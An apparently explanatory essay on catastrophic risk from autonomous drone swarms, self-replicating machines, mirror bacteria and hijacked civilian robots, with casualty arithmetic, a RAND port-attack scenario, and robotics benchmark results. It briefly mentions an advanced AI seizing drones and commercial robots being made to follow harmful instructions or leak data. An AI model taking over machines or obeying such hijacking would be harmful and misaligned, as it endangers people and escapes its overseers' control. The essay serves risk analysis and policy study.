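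If every drone needs a pilot, the number of trained pilots limits the size of an attack, but an attacker with autonomous drones can launch as many as they can afford. Russell compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same operation as often as necessary. In 2023 he told the Lords committee that a small group might launch tens of thousands of these weapons, or conceivably millions, with the lethal effect of a hydrogen bomb. He imagined that they could become as cheap as a landmine, about £6, and spread as widely as the AK-47, of which some 100 million are outside government hands. Attackers might also find the drones more useful than nuclear weapons, because drones could select victims by age, sex or ethnicity and would not leave the area radioactive.

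The war in Ukraine has tested part of this argument. In 2017 Russell thought that a few dozen drones could have human pilots but that tens of thousands could not. Both armies now use far more than that with human pilots, because one pilot can fly many drones in succession. But this takes a force of 100,000 people, and they attack over months rather than all at once. Autonomy would matter most to an attacker who wanted a single enormous attack or had no army. However, a small group without an army would also find it hardest to obtain the drones, which weakens Russell's argument. Russell accepts this, and doubts that Islamic State could have set up a factory producing millions of them. He therefore proposes banning mass production, so that no large stocks exist for such a group to buy.

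### Scharre's reply

Scharre was one of the film's sharpest critics. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), the opening of an article for *IEEE Spectrum*, he called the film effective propaganda and a failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions that he thought it relied on:

- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
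- no effective defence against them will exist;
- governments will be unable to keep military weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists will be able to launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". He argued that every military technology meets countermeasures and that work on stopping small drones was already under way. He also thought a ban would do little about terrorists who built crude versions themselves.

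Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure to a very large swarm. He largely agreed with Scharre about home-made weapons but thought the point unimportant, since someone with a few dozen drones may as well pilot them. He said the chemical weapons treaty works in much the same way, in that small quantities of chemical weapons remain easy to make but nobody mass-produces them.

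Nine years later, the first assumption is half true. Governments do mass-produce small lethal drones, but for use on the battlefield rather than for massacring civilians. The record on defences is mixed. Drones cause most of the casualties in a war where both armies work constantly to stop them, so there seems to be no simple remedy. But the ratio of about 19 drones per casualty suggests that defences, cover and technical failure still stop many of them. The two assumptions about terrorists have had no comparable test.

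A state with other means of mass killing might also not choose drones. Maas and colleagues examine a calculation by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who assumed $100 per drone and a 50% success rate, then doubled the cost to cover delivery. By this estimate, causing 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. A North Korean nuclear warhead costs an estimated $18 million to $53 million, so drones would not be dramatically cheaper, although a state without access to fissile material might find them easier to obtain.

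Maas and colleagues also thought limited supply would hold back any attack on the scale of a million deaths. They cited a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Janes that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in a decade. If Manturov is right, Russia alone can now make that many in a few hours, although Janes was probably counting larger aircraft, so the comparison isn't exact. Their supply argument is now much weaker, but their other reasons for doubt still apply: the problem of delivery and the lack of a political motive when more destructive weapons are available.

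Opinion is divided on whether armed drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that some classes of autonomous weapons are, and that states may use them more readily than nuclear weapons. Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist, accepts that there may be a case for banning small anti-personnel weapons but finds the comparison to weapons of mass destruction unproven (University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*).

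### Turchin's assessment of extinction

Russell and Scharre were arguing about mass killing, but *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, which Turchin wrote in about 2018, asks whether drones could kill everyone. Turchin starts with a deliberately crude calculation, ignoring defences and motives, rounding the world's population up to 10 billion, and assuming one drone per person that always arrives and kills. The cheapest camera drones cost about $30 at the time, so the total would be $300 billion, more than Turchin thought even a superpower would pay. To keep the total within $100 billion, each drone could cost no more than $10. Turchin estimated that costs fall about sevenfold when production rises a thousandfold, which might bring the price down to $1.30.

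For the risk to be real, several other things would have to be true as well:

- human-level AI would have to arrive some years later than a small, cheap autopilot good enough for a drone;
- drones, or larger craft carrying them, would need a range of more than 1,000 kilometres;
- defences would have to lag behind;
- the world would have to be in or near a conflict so intense that states stockpiled swarms capable of killing whole civilian populations.

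Even then, extinction would require somebody to order the stockpile to attack all humans, most likely by accident. Turchin put the chance at about 1% but gave no time period or calculation, so the figure is best read as an informed guess. He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation during a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

Drone production has grown enormously since 2018, which makes Turchin's scenario more plausible. But the scenario needs autonomous drones to arrive before advanced general AI, and general AI has advanced quickly while most drones in Ukraine still have pilots. The assumed price is also low for a weapon. The essay mentions an attack on a Russian base in Syria with 31 homemade drones costing about $200 each, and at that price ten billion would cost $2 trillion, excluding transport. Transport would also be difficult,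 since a billion 100-gram drones weigh 100,000 tonnes.

Turchin argues that once a robotic army exists, turning it on humanity would not require superintelligence. The program could be a loop of three instructions: find a human, kill the human, repeat. That seems right, but the loop needs little intelligence only because all the difficulty is left to the hardware. Finding humans includes searching every continent and island, and repeating the loop requires a fresh machine, a charged battery and transport to the next place.

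### The casualty arithmetic

A simple formula shows how much hardware is involved. If each machine kills at most one person, the expected number of deaths is

D = N × a × k

where N is the number of machines launched, a is the fraction that arrive, and k is the fraction of those arriving that kill. Suppose that 10% arrive and half of those kill. One machine in twenty then causes a death, which is close to the rough Ukrainian ratio, although that ratio also counts the badly wounded. The figures below are illustrations and not forecasts.

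| Machines launched | Fraction that arrive | Fraction of arrivals that kill | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 50% | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100,000 |
| 20 million | 10% | 50% | 1 million |
| 160 billion | 10% | 50% | 8 billion |

The number of drones hardly limits a state trying to kill thousands of people, since a hundred thousand is about a week of the Russian output that Manturov described. At that scale, the death toll depends mainly on the two fractions, which in turn depend on defences, shelter and how closely people are crowded. Even if both fractions were 100%, deaths in the first row would rise only twentyfold, so a higher toll would require more drones.

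Killing a million people would take about 17 months of the combined planned drone output of Russia and Ukraine, taken as 14 million a year, and some way of getting the drones within range of those people. Killing eight billion would take the same factories more than 11,000 years, or about 570 years if every drone killed one person. But Russian production rose about thirtyfold in three years, and another rise of that size in both countries would cut the 570 years to 19. Manufacturing is therefore a weaker barrier to extinction than it appears from current output.

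Reaching everyone is harder, because the formula gives an average and extinction requires that no one survive. If the drones do not coordinate, and each person faces m independent attacks with a 5% chance of death in each, the expected number of survivors is 8 billion × 0.95^m. This falls below one only when m reaches about 445, which would take some 3.6 trillion drones. Drones that shared information and attacked only people still alive would need about 160 billion, so coordination, which is a cognitive ability, would reduce the number required by a factor of more than twenty. Coordination would not help the drones reach the crew of a submarine or the inhabitants of a remote island, for whom a is close to zero, and Turchin allows that some of them might survive.

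Some drones could each carry enough munitions to kill many people, so the assumption of one death per drone would no longer hold. Maas and colleagues point out that the bottleneck would then be the supply of munitions rather than the supply of drones.

### Deliberate use, malfunction and loss of control

Almost all the harm drones have done so far was deliberate. People chose the enemy, sent the drones and usually guided them to the target. The harm in Russell's scenario is also deliberate, and autonomy lets a few people do what once took an army. The drones' lack of understanding makes no difference, because the attackers decide what the attack is for.

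Perlo and colleagues list the usual causes of accidental harm by robots, including badly specified goals, faulty hardware, and conditions that differ from the simulations in which a model trained. Weapons with automatic modes have had a few such accidents. Scharre mentions incidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system hit its own side. An autonomous drone that lost its target could do more harm than a stray shell, because it might fly on and find somebody else. If ten thousand drones run the same software, they may all make the same mistake about a crowd. But an accident can involve only the drones that are loaded and ready at the time, and small battery-powered ones soon come down. When Turchin was writing, they flew for around ten minutes. A malfunction could plausibly kill hundreds or thousands of people, but it could kill millions only if somebody had already built and armed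 a stockpile and placed it within reach of them.

Loss of control could take several forms. An attacker might hack a drone fleet, much as one might take over civilian robots, but a person would still be using the drones deliberately. Scharre worries more about what he calls a "flash war", in which the autonomous systems of two countries react to each other faster than people can follow. The idea comes from financial markets, where trading programs have caused sudden crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too violently, but opposing armies have no such mechanism. A flash war could happen even if every machine worked as its designers intended. A highly capable AI might also seize existing drones for its own ends, though this would require more than modest intelligence.

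None of these routes makes the drones independent of people. The drones depend on factories, chargers, transport and a very large workforce. A swarm that killed the people maintaining it would be useless within days, if not hours.

### The UN talks of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. At the treaty's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries favoured such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so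 any of the three could block the proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

On 21 November, the delegates agreed on a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with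 limits on the rest. Some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

In December 2017 Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even, and named Russia as the country most likely to obstruct one. The new mandate runs until 2028, so the convention is very unlikely to produce a ban by December 2027.

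Even a treaty would be difficult to enforce. Russell regards the spread of the software as inevitable and would ban the physical weapons, whose mass production is hard to hide. But Russia and Ukraine already make piloted drones by the million, and a piloted drone may need only new software to become autonomous. To prevent this, Russell suggested to the Lords committee that a treaty should also regulate piloted drones, by requiring a physical separation between the onboard computer and the circuit that fires the weapon, which no change of software could bypass. Inspectors would have to examine the wiring of ordinary battlefield drones, and the countries now using them in war would have to allow these inspections.

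## Machines that copy themselves without thinking

A drone swarm becomes useless within days of losing the people who build and charge it. A machine that could copy itself from whatever materials were around it would not depend on anyone, and in principle it could do enormous harm without any intelligence. Nobody has built such a machine, so nearly everything written about the danger consists of calculations and paper designs.

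The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. He imagined a machine with a mechanical arm and a tape of instructions, surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, and throws it back if not. It joins the right parts together until it has made a second machine, then copies the tape into that machine and switches it on. The NASA study *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the machine as doing all this "without really understanding what it is doing".

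Von Neumann's machine follows its tape while building, then simply duplicates the tape at the end. The tape therefore never has to describe itself, which answers an old objection that a self-copying machine would need a full description of itself, including a description of the description, and so on without end. Somebody still has to design the machine and write the tape, but after that the machine only needs to recognise parts.

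### Exponential copying

Every copy can also make copies, so the population doubles with each round. If making a copy takes time τ, one machine becomes 2^(t/τ) machines after time t.

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, put numbers to this for microscopic machines that feed on living matter. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that the simplest one would need about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and take perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. Starting from one such machine, and with nothing to slow it down, the formula gives these totals:

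| Doublings | Time elapsed | Total mass of machines |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 hour 23 minutes | 2 grams |
| 70 | 1 hour 57 minutes | 2 tonnes |
| 90 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 2 million tonnes |
| 109 | 3 hours 2 minutes | 1.1 trillion tonnes |

For well over an hour, the whole population would weigh less than a sheet of paper. The last figure is about equal to all the carbon in living things on Earth, and the machines would take half of that carbon in the final 100 seconds. They could not double again because none would be left. In practice, growth would slow much earlier because of waste heat and limited energy and raw materials, which the formula leaves out.

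### Drexler's "grey goo"

The engineer Eric Drexler made the danger famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Artificial "plants" with inedible leaves might also crowd out real ones. People came to call this the grey goo problem, although the machines need not be grey or gooey. Drexler chose the name to emphasise that replicators able to wipe out all life might be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass. The physicist Freeman Dyson had voiced an early form of the concern in a 1972 lecture, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

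Drexler thought a simple laboratory accident could start the process. Freitas considers that highly unlikely, because a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would be very hard to design and would probably take years of deliberate work. He sees more near-term risk in a much simpler machine that consumes a single uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. Such a machine could wreck road transport without killing the biosphere, and the resulting breakdown of food and medical deliveries might well be a catastrophe.

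### How fast replicators could consume living matter

Freitas estimated that a population released at one point and carried by the wind would need about a month to cover the globe, but that simultaneous release at 10,000 evenly spaced sites would cut this to six hours. He also found that a shortage of sulphur could slow copying. The machine designs of the time needed much more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a different design might need less.

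The machines would consume living matter partly for its energy. Plants and animals supply both carbon and fuel, while ordinary rock has almost no usable energy. But the machines would be made largely of diamond-like material, which stores more energy than the matter they consumed, so they might run short of fuel before converting all the carbon.

Waste heat is the tightest limit. Freitas took a figure from Drexler's later work, that building a kilogram of such machines would release about 100 megajoules, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. The Earth can shed this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. The shortest possible time for the last doubling is therefore

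t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

where E is the heat released in that doubling, R is the Earth's radius, ε is how efficiently the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant, T is the surface temperature in kelvins and P is the power already arriving from the sun. The equation leaves out greenhouse gases, which would make the warming worse. From a starting average of about 8°C in this simplified model, it gives:

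| Average surface temperature | Shortest final doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months |
| 27°C | 4 months |
| 47°C | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 100°C | 12 days |
| 227°C | 3 to 4 days |

The three-hour scenario is therefore impossible for machines of this kind, because long before they reached that speed they would boil or burn the matter they fed on. Drexler thought a nearly perfect process might release a thousandth as much heat, which would allow a final doubling in about 17 minutes without boiling the oceans, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

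Heat would also reveal the machines. Freitas concluded that they would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C, which he put near the threshold for immediate detection. But his table gives roughly that figure for the last doubling alone, and he estimates that the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long, so the total may be closer to three years. A population that grew even more slowly might escape notice by satellites, but it would need many years and would have to consume plants faster than they regrow.

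The physics here is more reliable than the reassurance Freitas draws from it. He assumes that defenders would be watching all the time and would have microscopic machines as advanced as the replicators. One of his own scenarios allows much less warning. Airborne machines living on sunlight and carbon dioxide could multiply from a single machine and block all sunlight within two days, ignoring the time they needed to spread. Complete darkness would come only three and a half hours after a measurable 1% dimming. Freitas thinks sensitive dust monitors could raise the alarm earlier, and he proposes a planet-wide net carried by defensive nanorobots, which, like the replicators, do not exist. An attacker could also let machines multiply quietly and switch them to destruction later. Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building free-living replicators in hardware, together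 with constant infrared monitoring from space.

### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

By 2004 Drexler had changed his mind about how molecular manufacturing would work. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, published in the journal *Nanotechnology*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that tiny machines could make goods in bulk without being able to survive on their own. The equipment would sit inside a factory and be unable to move about, feed on natural materials or mutate. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that runaway replicators were physically possible, but nobody could build one with the tools of the day, according to a press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). They still wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous replicator.

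*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a related scheme in which tiny robotic arms build more arms, in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The book calls the scheme "inherently safe" because the arms need ready-made parts, power and control signals from outside. Cutting off any one of these supplies stops the growth.

This makes an accident much less likely, since manufacturers would have no commercial reason to build a free-living replicator. It does little to stop someone who wants one as a weapon. Drexler called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*. He and Phoenix worried more that advanced nanotechnology could be used to make powerful weapons that do not replicate, which would be easier to build and more attractive to governments.

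Laboratories have built far simpler things. *Molecular Manufacturing*, an article from Dartmouth College, describes a cube made of DNA and a two-legged DNA strand that can "walk" along larger molecules. Neither gathers raw materials and copies itself. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the kind of factory Phoenix and Drexler described, and some researchers doubt that one is feasible.

### NASA's lunar factory and the problem of closure

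Von Neumann's machine was supplied with ready-made parts. A real one would have to make them. Its closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it can supply. NASA ran into this problem at a 1980 summer study, where participants designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon.

The plan began with a "seed" of 100 tonnes. Robots would mine the lunar soil and melt some of it into paving, a chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other machinery would turn those into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The seed would measure 120 metres across and use 1.7 megawatts. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because it was roughly the payload of four Apollo missions and partly because some equipment is hard to make smaller. The smallest practical version of one chemical plant weighed about a tonne, and the factory needed two.

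After a year of setup, the factory would make its own weight in new machinery each year. Simple doubling would give 512 factories in the tenth year and about three billion, enough to cover the Moon, in a little over 32 years. If the factories cooperated on each new copy, growth would be faster, and after 18 years their yearly output could match that of all human industry at the time. Freitas and Gilbreath stress that their figures for the components are only crude estimates.

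Earlier studies of space manufacturing, which did not aim at full self-copying, had put achievable closure at 90 to 96%. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Merkle note that the NASA team aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily in information. People on Earth could therefore still have directed the work. This was a goal for a paper design, and no factory has tested it.

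Even a small gap in closure requires large imports as the factories multiply. At 96% closure, each new 100-tonne factory needs four tonnes of imports. When 512 factories each build a copy in the same year, they need 2,048 tonnes, and the demand doubles every year after that. If the shipments stop, the copying stops once stocks run out, even if there is plenty of soil and sunlight.

The last few per cent are the hardest, partly because every machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, which may need further machines. If each part requires on average r new ones, the total grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r), provided r is less than one. At r = 0.5 the list of parts doubles, at 0.9 it grows tenfold, and at one or above it never ends. Another reason is that a factory also has to make the tools that make its parts, as *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper from Carleton University,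 points out.

Rare elements are the other difficulty. The team calculated that a factory would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of product to achieve more than 90% closure. Full closure would take 45 kilograms for the team's own design, which used only 18 elements, and nearly three tonnes for a factory using the 84 elements that American industry consumed. The designers therefore removed as many exotic materials as they could.

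Microchips were still a problem. The team allowed seven tonnes for a plant to make them, which looks very optimistic beside a modern chip factory and its many suppliers. Human industry as a whole makes all its own machines, so full closure is clearly possible at some size, but Freitas and Gilbreath say the minimum size is unknown. Whether AI systems could run their own chip and power industry on Earth also depends on that minimum size.

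### Mirror bacteria as a living comparison

Unlike the lunar factory, a bacterium can make every part of its offspring from its surroundings, with no factory, supplier or plan. A replicator like this does damage by turning its surroundings into more of itself, so its ability to do harm is largely the same as its ability to persist, and neither requires thought. A free-living replicator could go on multiplying after its victims were dead, at least until it ran out of food.

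Immune systems, predators and competitors keep ordinary bacteria from consuming the biosphere. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), 38 scientists warned that many natural defences would probably fail against mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. They could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". Two of them said in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology, and thought such organisms could be built within 10 to 30 years.

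The warning is speculative too, since nobody has observed a mirror organism. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that such an organism might find fewer nutrients it could use. British government science advisers have also pointed out that the mirrored structure could make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24 News' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026). The comparison with grey goo is still useful, because self-copying cells exist and the open question is how well a mirrored one would survive, whereas it is uncertain whether anyone could build Drexler's replicators at all.

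No group is known to be trying to create mirror life, and John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in 2025 that almost everyone agreed creating it was a very bad idea (Focus, *Зеркальная жизнь — очень плохая идея*, July 2026). The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic, and the World Health Organization estimated that the technology was at least about a decade away. Specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the risks and possible rules. Current proposals include refusing to fund the creation of such organisms, screening orders for synthetic genetic material and restricting AI systems that could help create them, while still allowing work on individual mirror molecules for medicine.

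In July 2026 the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. According to KZ24 News's summary of the argument, regulators usually correct their mistakes as they go, but it might be too late to do so once the first viable organism exists. Controls would have to apply before then, because afterwards the organism could reproduce without anyone's approval.

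## Civilian robots under hostile control

Millions of civilian robots already work in streets, warehouses and homes. An attacker who could take them over would not need to build a robot army. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from acting for an adversary.

Manufacturers can often send new software to every robot of a given model at once. Anyone who took over that process, or found a flaw that many robots shared, could remotely change how all those robots behaved. Vermeer and colleagues compare this to an insider threat, because the robots would already be inside the places an attacker wanted to reach.

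A flaw shared by many robots could turn a crime into a catastrophe. Suppose there are a million robots, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling under hostile control in a given year. If those chances are independent, attackers will control about 1,000 robots and almost never more than 1,100. If one flaw affects every robot, the average is still 1,000, but attackers get no robots in 999 years out of 1,000 and all one million in the remaining year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters whether many robots run the same software or come from the same few suppliers.

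Most of the paper concerns attackers who have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI capable of any intellectual task that a human can do, far beyond a modest system. Breaking into the robots may take great skill, but directing them afterward may take much less. The robots themselves don't have to be intelligent enough to do either.

### Attackers and levels of damage

Vermeer and colleagues consider what three kinds of attacker might do with AGI and hijacked robots, at four levels of harm:

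| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, officials and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare by people, AI and robots |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
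| Individuals | Stalking people and their families, extortion | Isolated or sporadic assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

Every attacker in the table has AGI, but the worst outcome ranges from one mass-casualty event when the attacker is an individual to general warfare when it is a state. The difference presumably comes from money, organisation and access to machines.

The paper's most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones deliver explosives to fuel tanks while other vehicles block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs might be slow if robots had replaced many of the people who knew how to make them.

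Explosives and stored fuel would do most of the damage in this example, and the robots would mainly provide transport. Somebody would have to obtain and load the explosives, so a remote hijacker would need accomplices or robots dexterous enough to do this. A heavy driverless vehicle could kill people in a crowd without such help, but it would be hard to reach the paper's highest level of damage through collisions alone.

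### How many robots there are, and of what kinds

Vermeer and colleagues most fear a highly mobile robot with dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI model. Such a robot could reach its target, use tools and do jobs its makers never planned. Because the model would run on board, the robot could pursue a general goal even if defenders cut its connection to the outside.

Few of today's robots have all three. The paper's total of "millions" combines mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. A driverless car is fast, heavy and full of electronics, but has no hands. A robot vacuum cleaner can't pick anything up or hit anyone hard, and a factory arm usually stays in one place. Humanoids come closest to having all three, but in September 2025 the paper described their market as nascent. Many of the leading makers are Chinese, which adds to RAND's worry that the United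 States could depend on a rival for machines that share a weakness.

The total will probably grow. The paper uses a forecast by the research firm ABI that mobile robot shipments would reach 2.8 million by 2030. But forecasts for household robots have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Demand can also change quickly, as it did for drones in Russia.

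### What AI models can do with a robot's body

Many advanced robots use two AI models. A language model plans a task, such as fetching a cup from the kitchen, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and instructions into joint movements.

In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs tested planning on its own. In October 2025, they put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot and asked them to deliver butter. The six tasks included finding packages near the door, working out which one held the butter and waiting for the recipient to confirm the pickup. Each model tried each task five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, while three people who steered the same robot through a web page averaged 95%. In one task, the recipient had moved from the place marked on the map, and no model noticed and asked where they were.

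Poor movement and poor judgement sometimes combined. One model tried to warn people about a staircase by driving the robot closer to photograph it, and the robot went over the edge. At first the models also sent the robot down stairs because nobody had told them it had wheels.

Newer models do better, but how well depends heavily on how they connect to the robot. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave language models control of several bodies, including a simulated humanoid. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, and none got a fallen humanoid back on its feet. Direct control of a walking robot in real time would need about 83 commands a second, and the models could manage at best one every two and a half seconds. (The simulation paused between commands so that slowness alone would not decide the result.)

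The models did much better when a separate controller handled the movements. When they directly controlled an arm in a simulated kitchen, they finished at most 5.5% of the tasks, but they succeeded far more often when a vision-language-action model (VLA) proposed each movement. On a set of ten tasks, one model's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it was given just a movable cursor that reported what lay under it and how far away that was.

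In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* reported tests of nine models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task ten times in unfamiliar rooms. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced.

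| Task | Result across the nine models |
|---|---|
| Walk to a goal without moving any packages | Success in every attempt |
| Play a given tune on a toy piano | Most models succeeded in most attempts |
| Put a dish in the dishwasher | 5 dishes in the rack in 90 attempts |
| Put laundry in the washing machine | No item in the machine at the end of any attempt |

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Grasping was the main weakness. Whenever a model successfully moved a box to a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers around it. In a separate test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, despite being warned that it was fragile.

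These results come from a simulation, and real rooms are messier. But language models have also done well with real robot arms. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap arm. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the fifth attempt as remarkably good. Robocurve, a company that tests robots, asked Astra to stand three bottles upright. The model succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software and in all ten with an improved version, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Astra itself had not changed, so the improvement came from the control software.

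Someone who hijacked a humanoid robot today could probably make it walk across a building, but could not rely on it to pick up and use whatever it found there. That could change quickly, since better control software may be enough. A robot also needs little dexterity to push somebody over or carry a box between its palms.

Breaking into robots may be easier than using their hands for physical tasks. Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have already made commercially available robots follow harmful instructions, and they cite work in which commercial robots disclosed proprietary information. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson note that each layer of an intelligent robot's software and hardware has its own weaknesses, and that a failure in one layer can affect every layer that depends on it. None of these findings shows that anyone could take over a million robots at once, which would require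 a flaw shared across the whole fleet or control of its update system.

### Giving a robot only what its job needs

RAND proposes safe design first, then security against tampering and hacking, and finally laws on the riskiest uses. Vermeer and colleagues think existing good practice for cyber-physical systems could handle the risk in most settings if people applied it properly. For the remaining cases, they propose a grid that compares a robot's capability with the place where it works.

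A robot built for one task, such as vacuuming floors, needs few rules in a home or office. The same robot might need more if it worked closely with vulnerable people or on a military base. The paper proposes banning it from a military command centre or the Oval Office, where the risk of spying or sabotage far outweighs the labour saved. Rules also become stricter as robots become more capable. A weaponised general-purpose robot with AGI would be illegal in every civilian setting, even if armed forces could use one.

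The grid accompanies least functionality, a cybersecurity principle under which a machine should have no ability that its task does not require. Designers would leave out unnecessary sensors, arms, speed, strength and computing power, and regulators would ask for a reason before allowing more. In the paper's example, a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid robot.

Physical limits protect against hijacking much better than software rules, because a hijacker who can rewrite a speed limit in the code still cannot give a weak motor more power. Limits on onboard computing are less dependable, because they work only if a useful AI model needs a large computer. Sharrock and colleagues note that the robotics company Figure uses a fairly small language model, with 7 billion parameters, to plan its humanoid's actions. If small models keep improving, a modest onboard computer may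 be enough for a hijacker too.

The principle also restricts each machine separately, while an attacker may control many kinds. In the port example, cars, drones and locomotives can together cut off the port, even though each does a job close to the one it was built for and has no more ability than that job requires.

Least functionality also conflicts with the main reason for buying a humanoid, which is that one machine can do many jobs. According to the paper, few, if any, restrictions have no economic cost. Enforcement would probably also be difficult, it says, because a manufacturer could comply with the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors could not easily check so many robots. Perlo and colleagues add that current robot rules suit neither highly autonomous machines nor ones that keep learning after sale, because a safety test covers only how a robot behaved when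 it was tested.

Several of RAND's other suggestions would slow an attack instead of making each robot weaker. One is to allow software updates only while a robot is stationary and physically connected to an authorised charging station. This would stop a hijacker from changing a moving robot's software over the air, though a malicious update from the manufacturer's own system could still reach the robot through that connection.

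### Would narrow AI make a strong robot safer?

One of the paper's policy options would keep AGI out of the software that controls mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones. It assumes that physically capable machines are safer when they are less intelligent. The controllers would instead use narrow AI, specialised for navigation and the robot's job, which could still handle surprises such as a blocked road. AGI could help to produce this software, but a person would have to authorise and supervise any controller that it built or downloaded.

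A hijacked robot that runs only a vision-language-action model (VLA) would probably be of little use to an attacker who wants it to do something it has never learned. Berman and colleagues found that a VLA did better alone on 40 familiar kitchen tasks than under the supervision of any language model. On three new tasks, it never succeeded alone, but it completed a significant portion of them when the strongest language model supervised it. The hijacker could instead steer the robot remotely, but would then need an operator for each robot, as with most of the armed drones in Ukraine.

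Narrow AI offers much less protection against misuse when the harmful act resembles the robot's normal work. A driverless truck can already drive to a destination, so a hijacker may only have to change the destination. A drone that can deliver a parcel needs no further intelligence to deliver something dangerous. The force, speed and range of these machines don't depend on the kind of AI controlling them.

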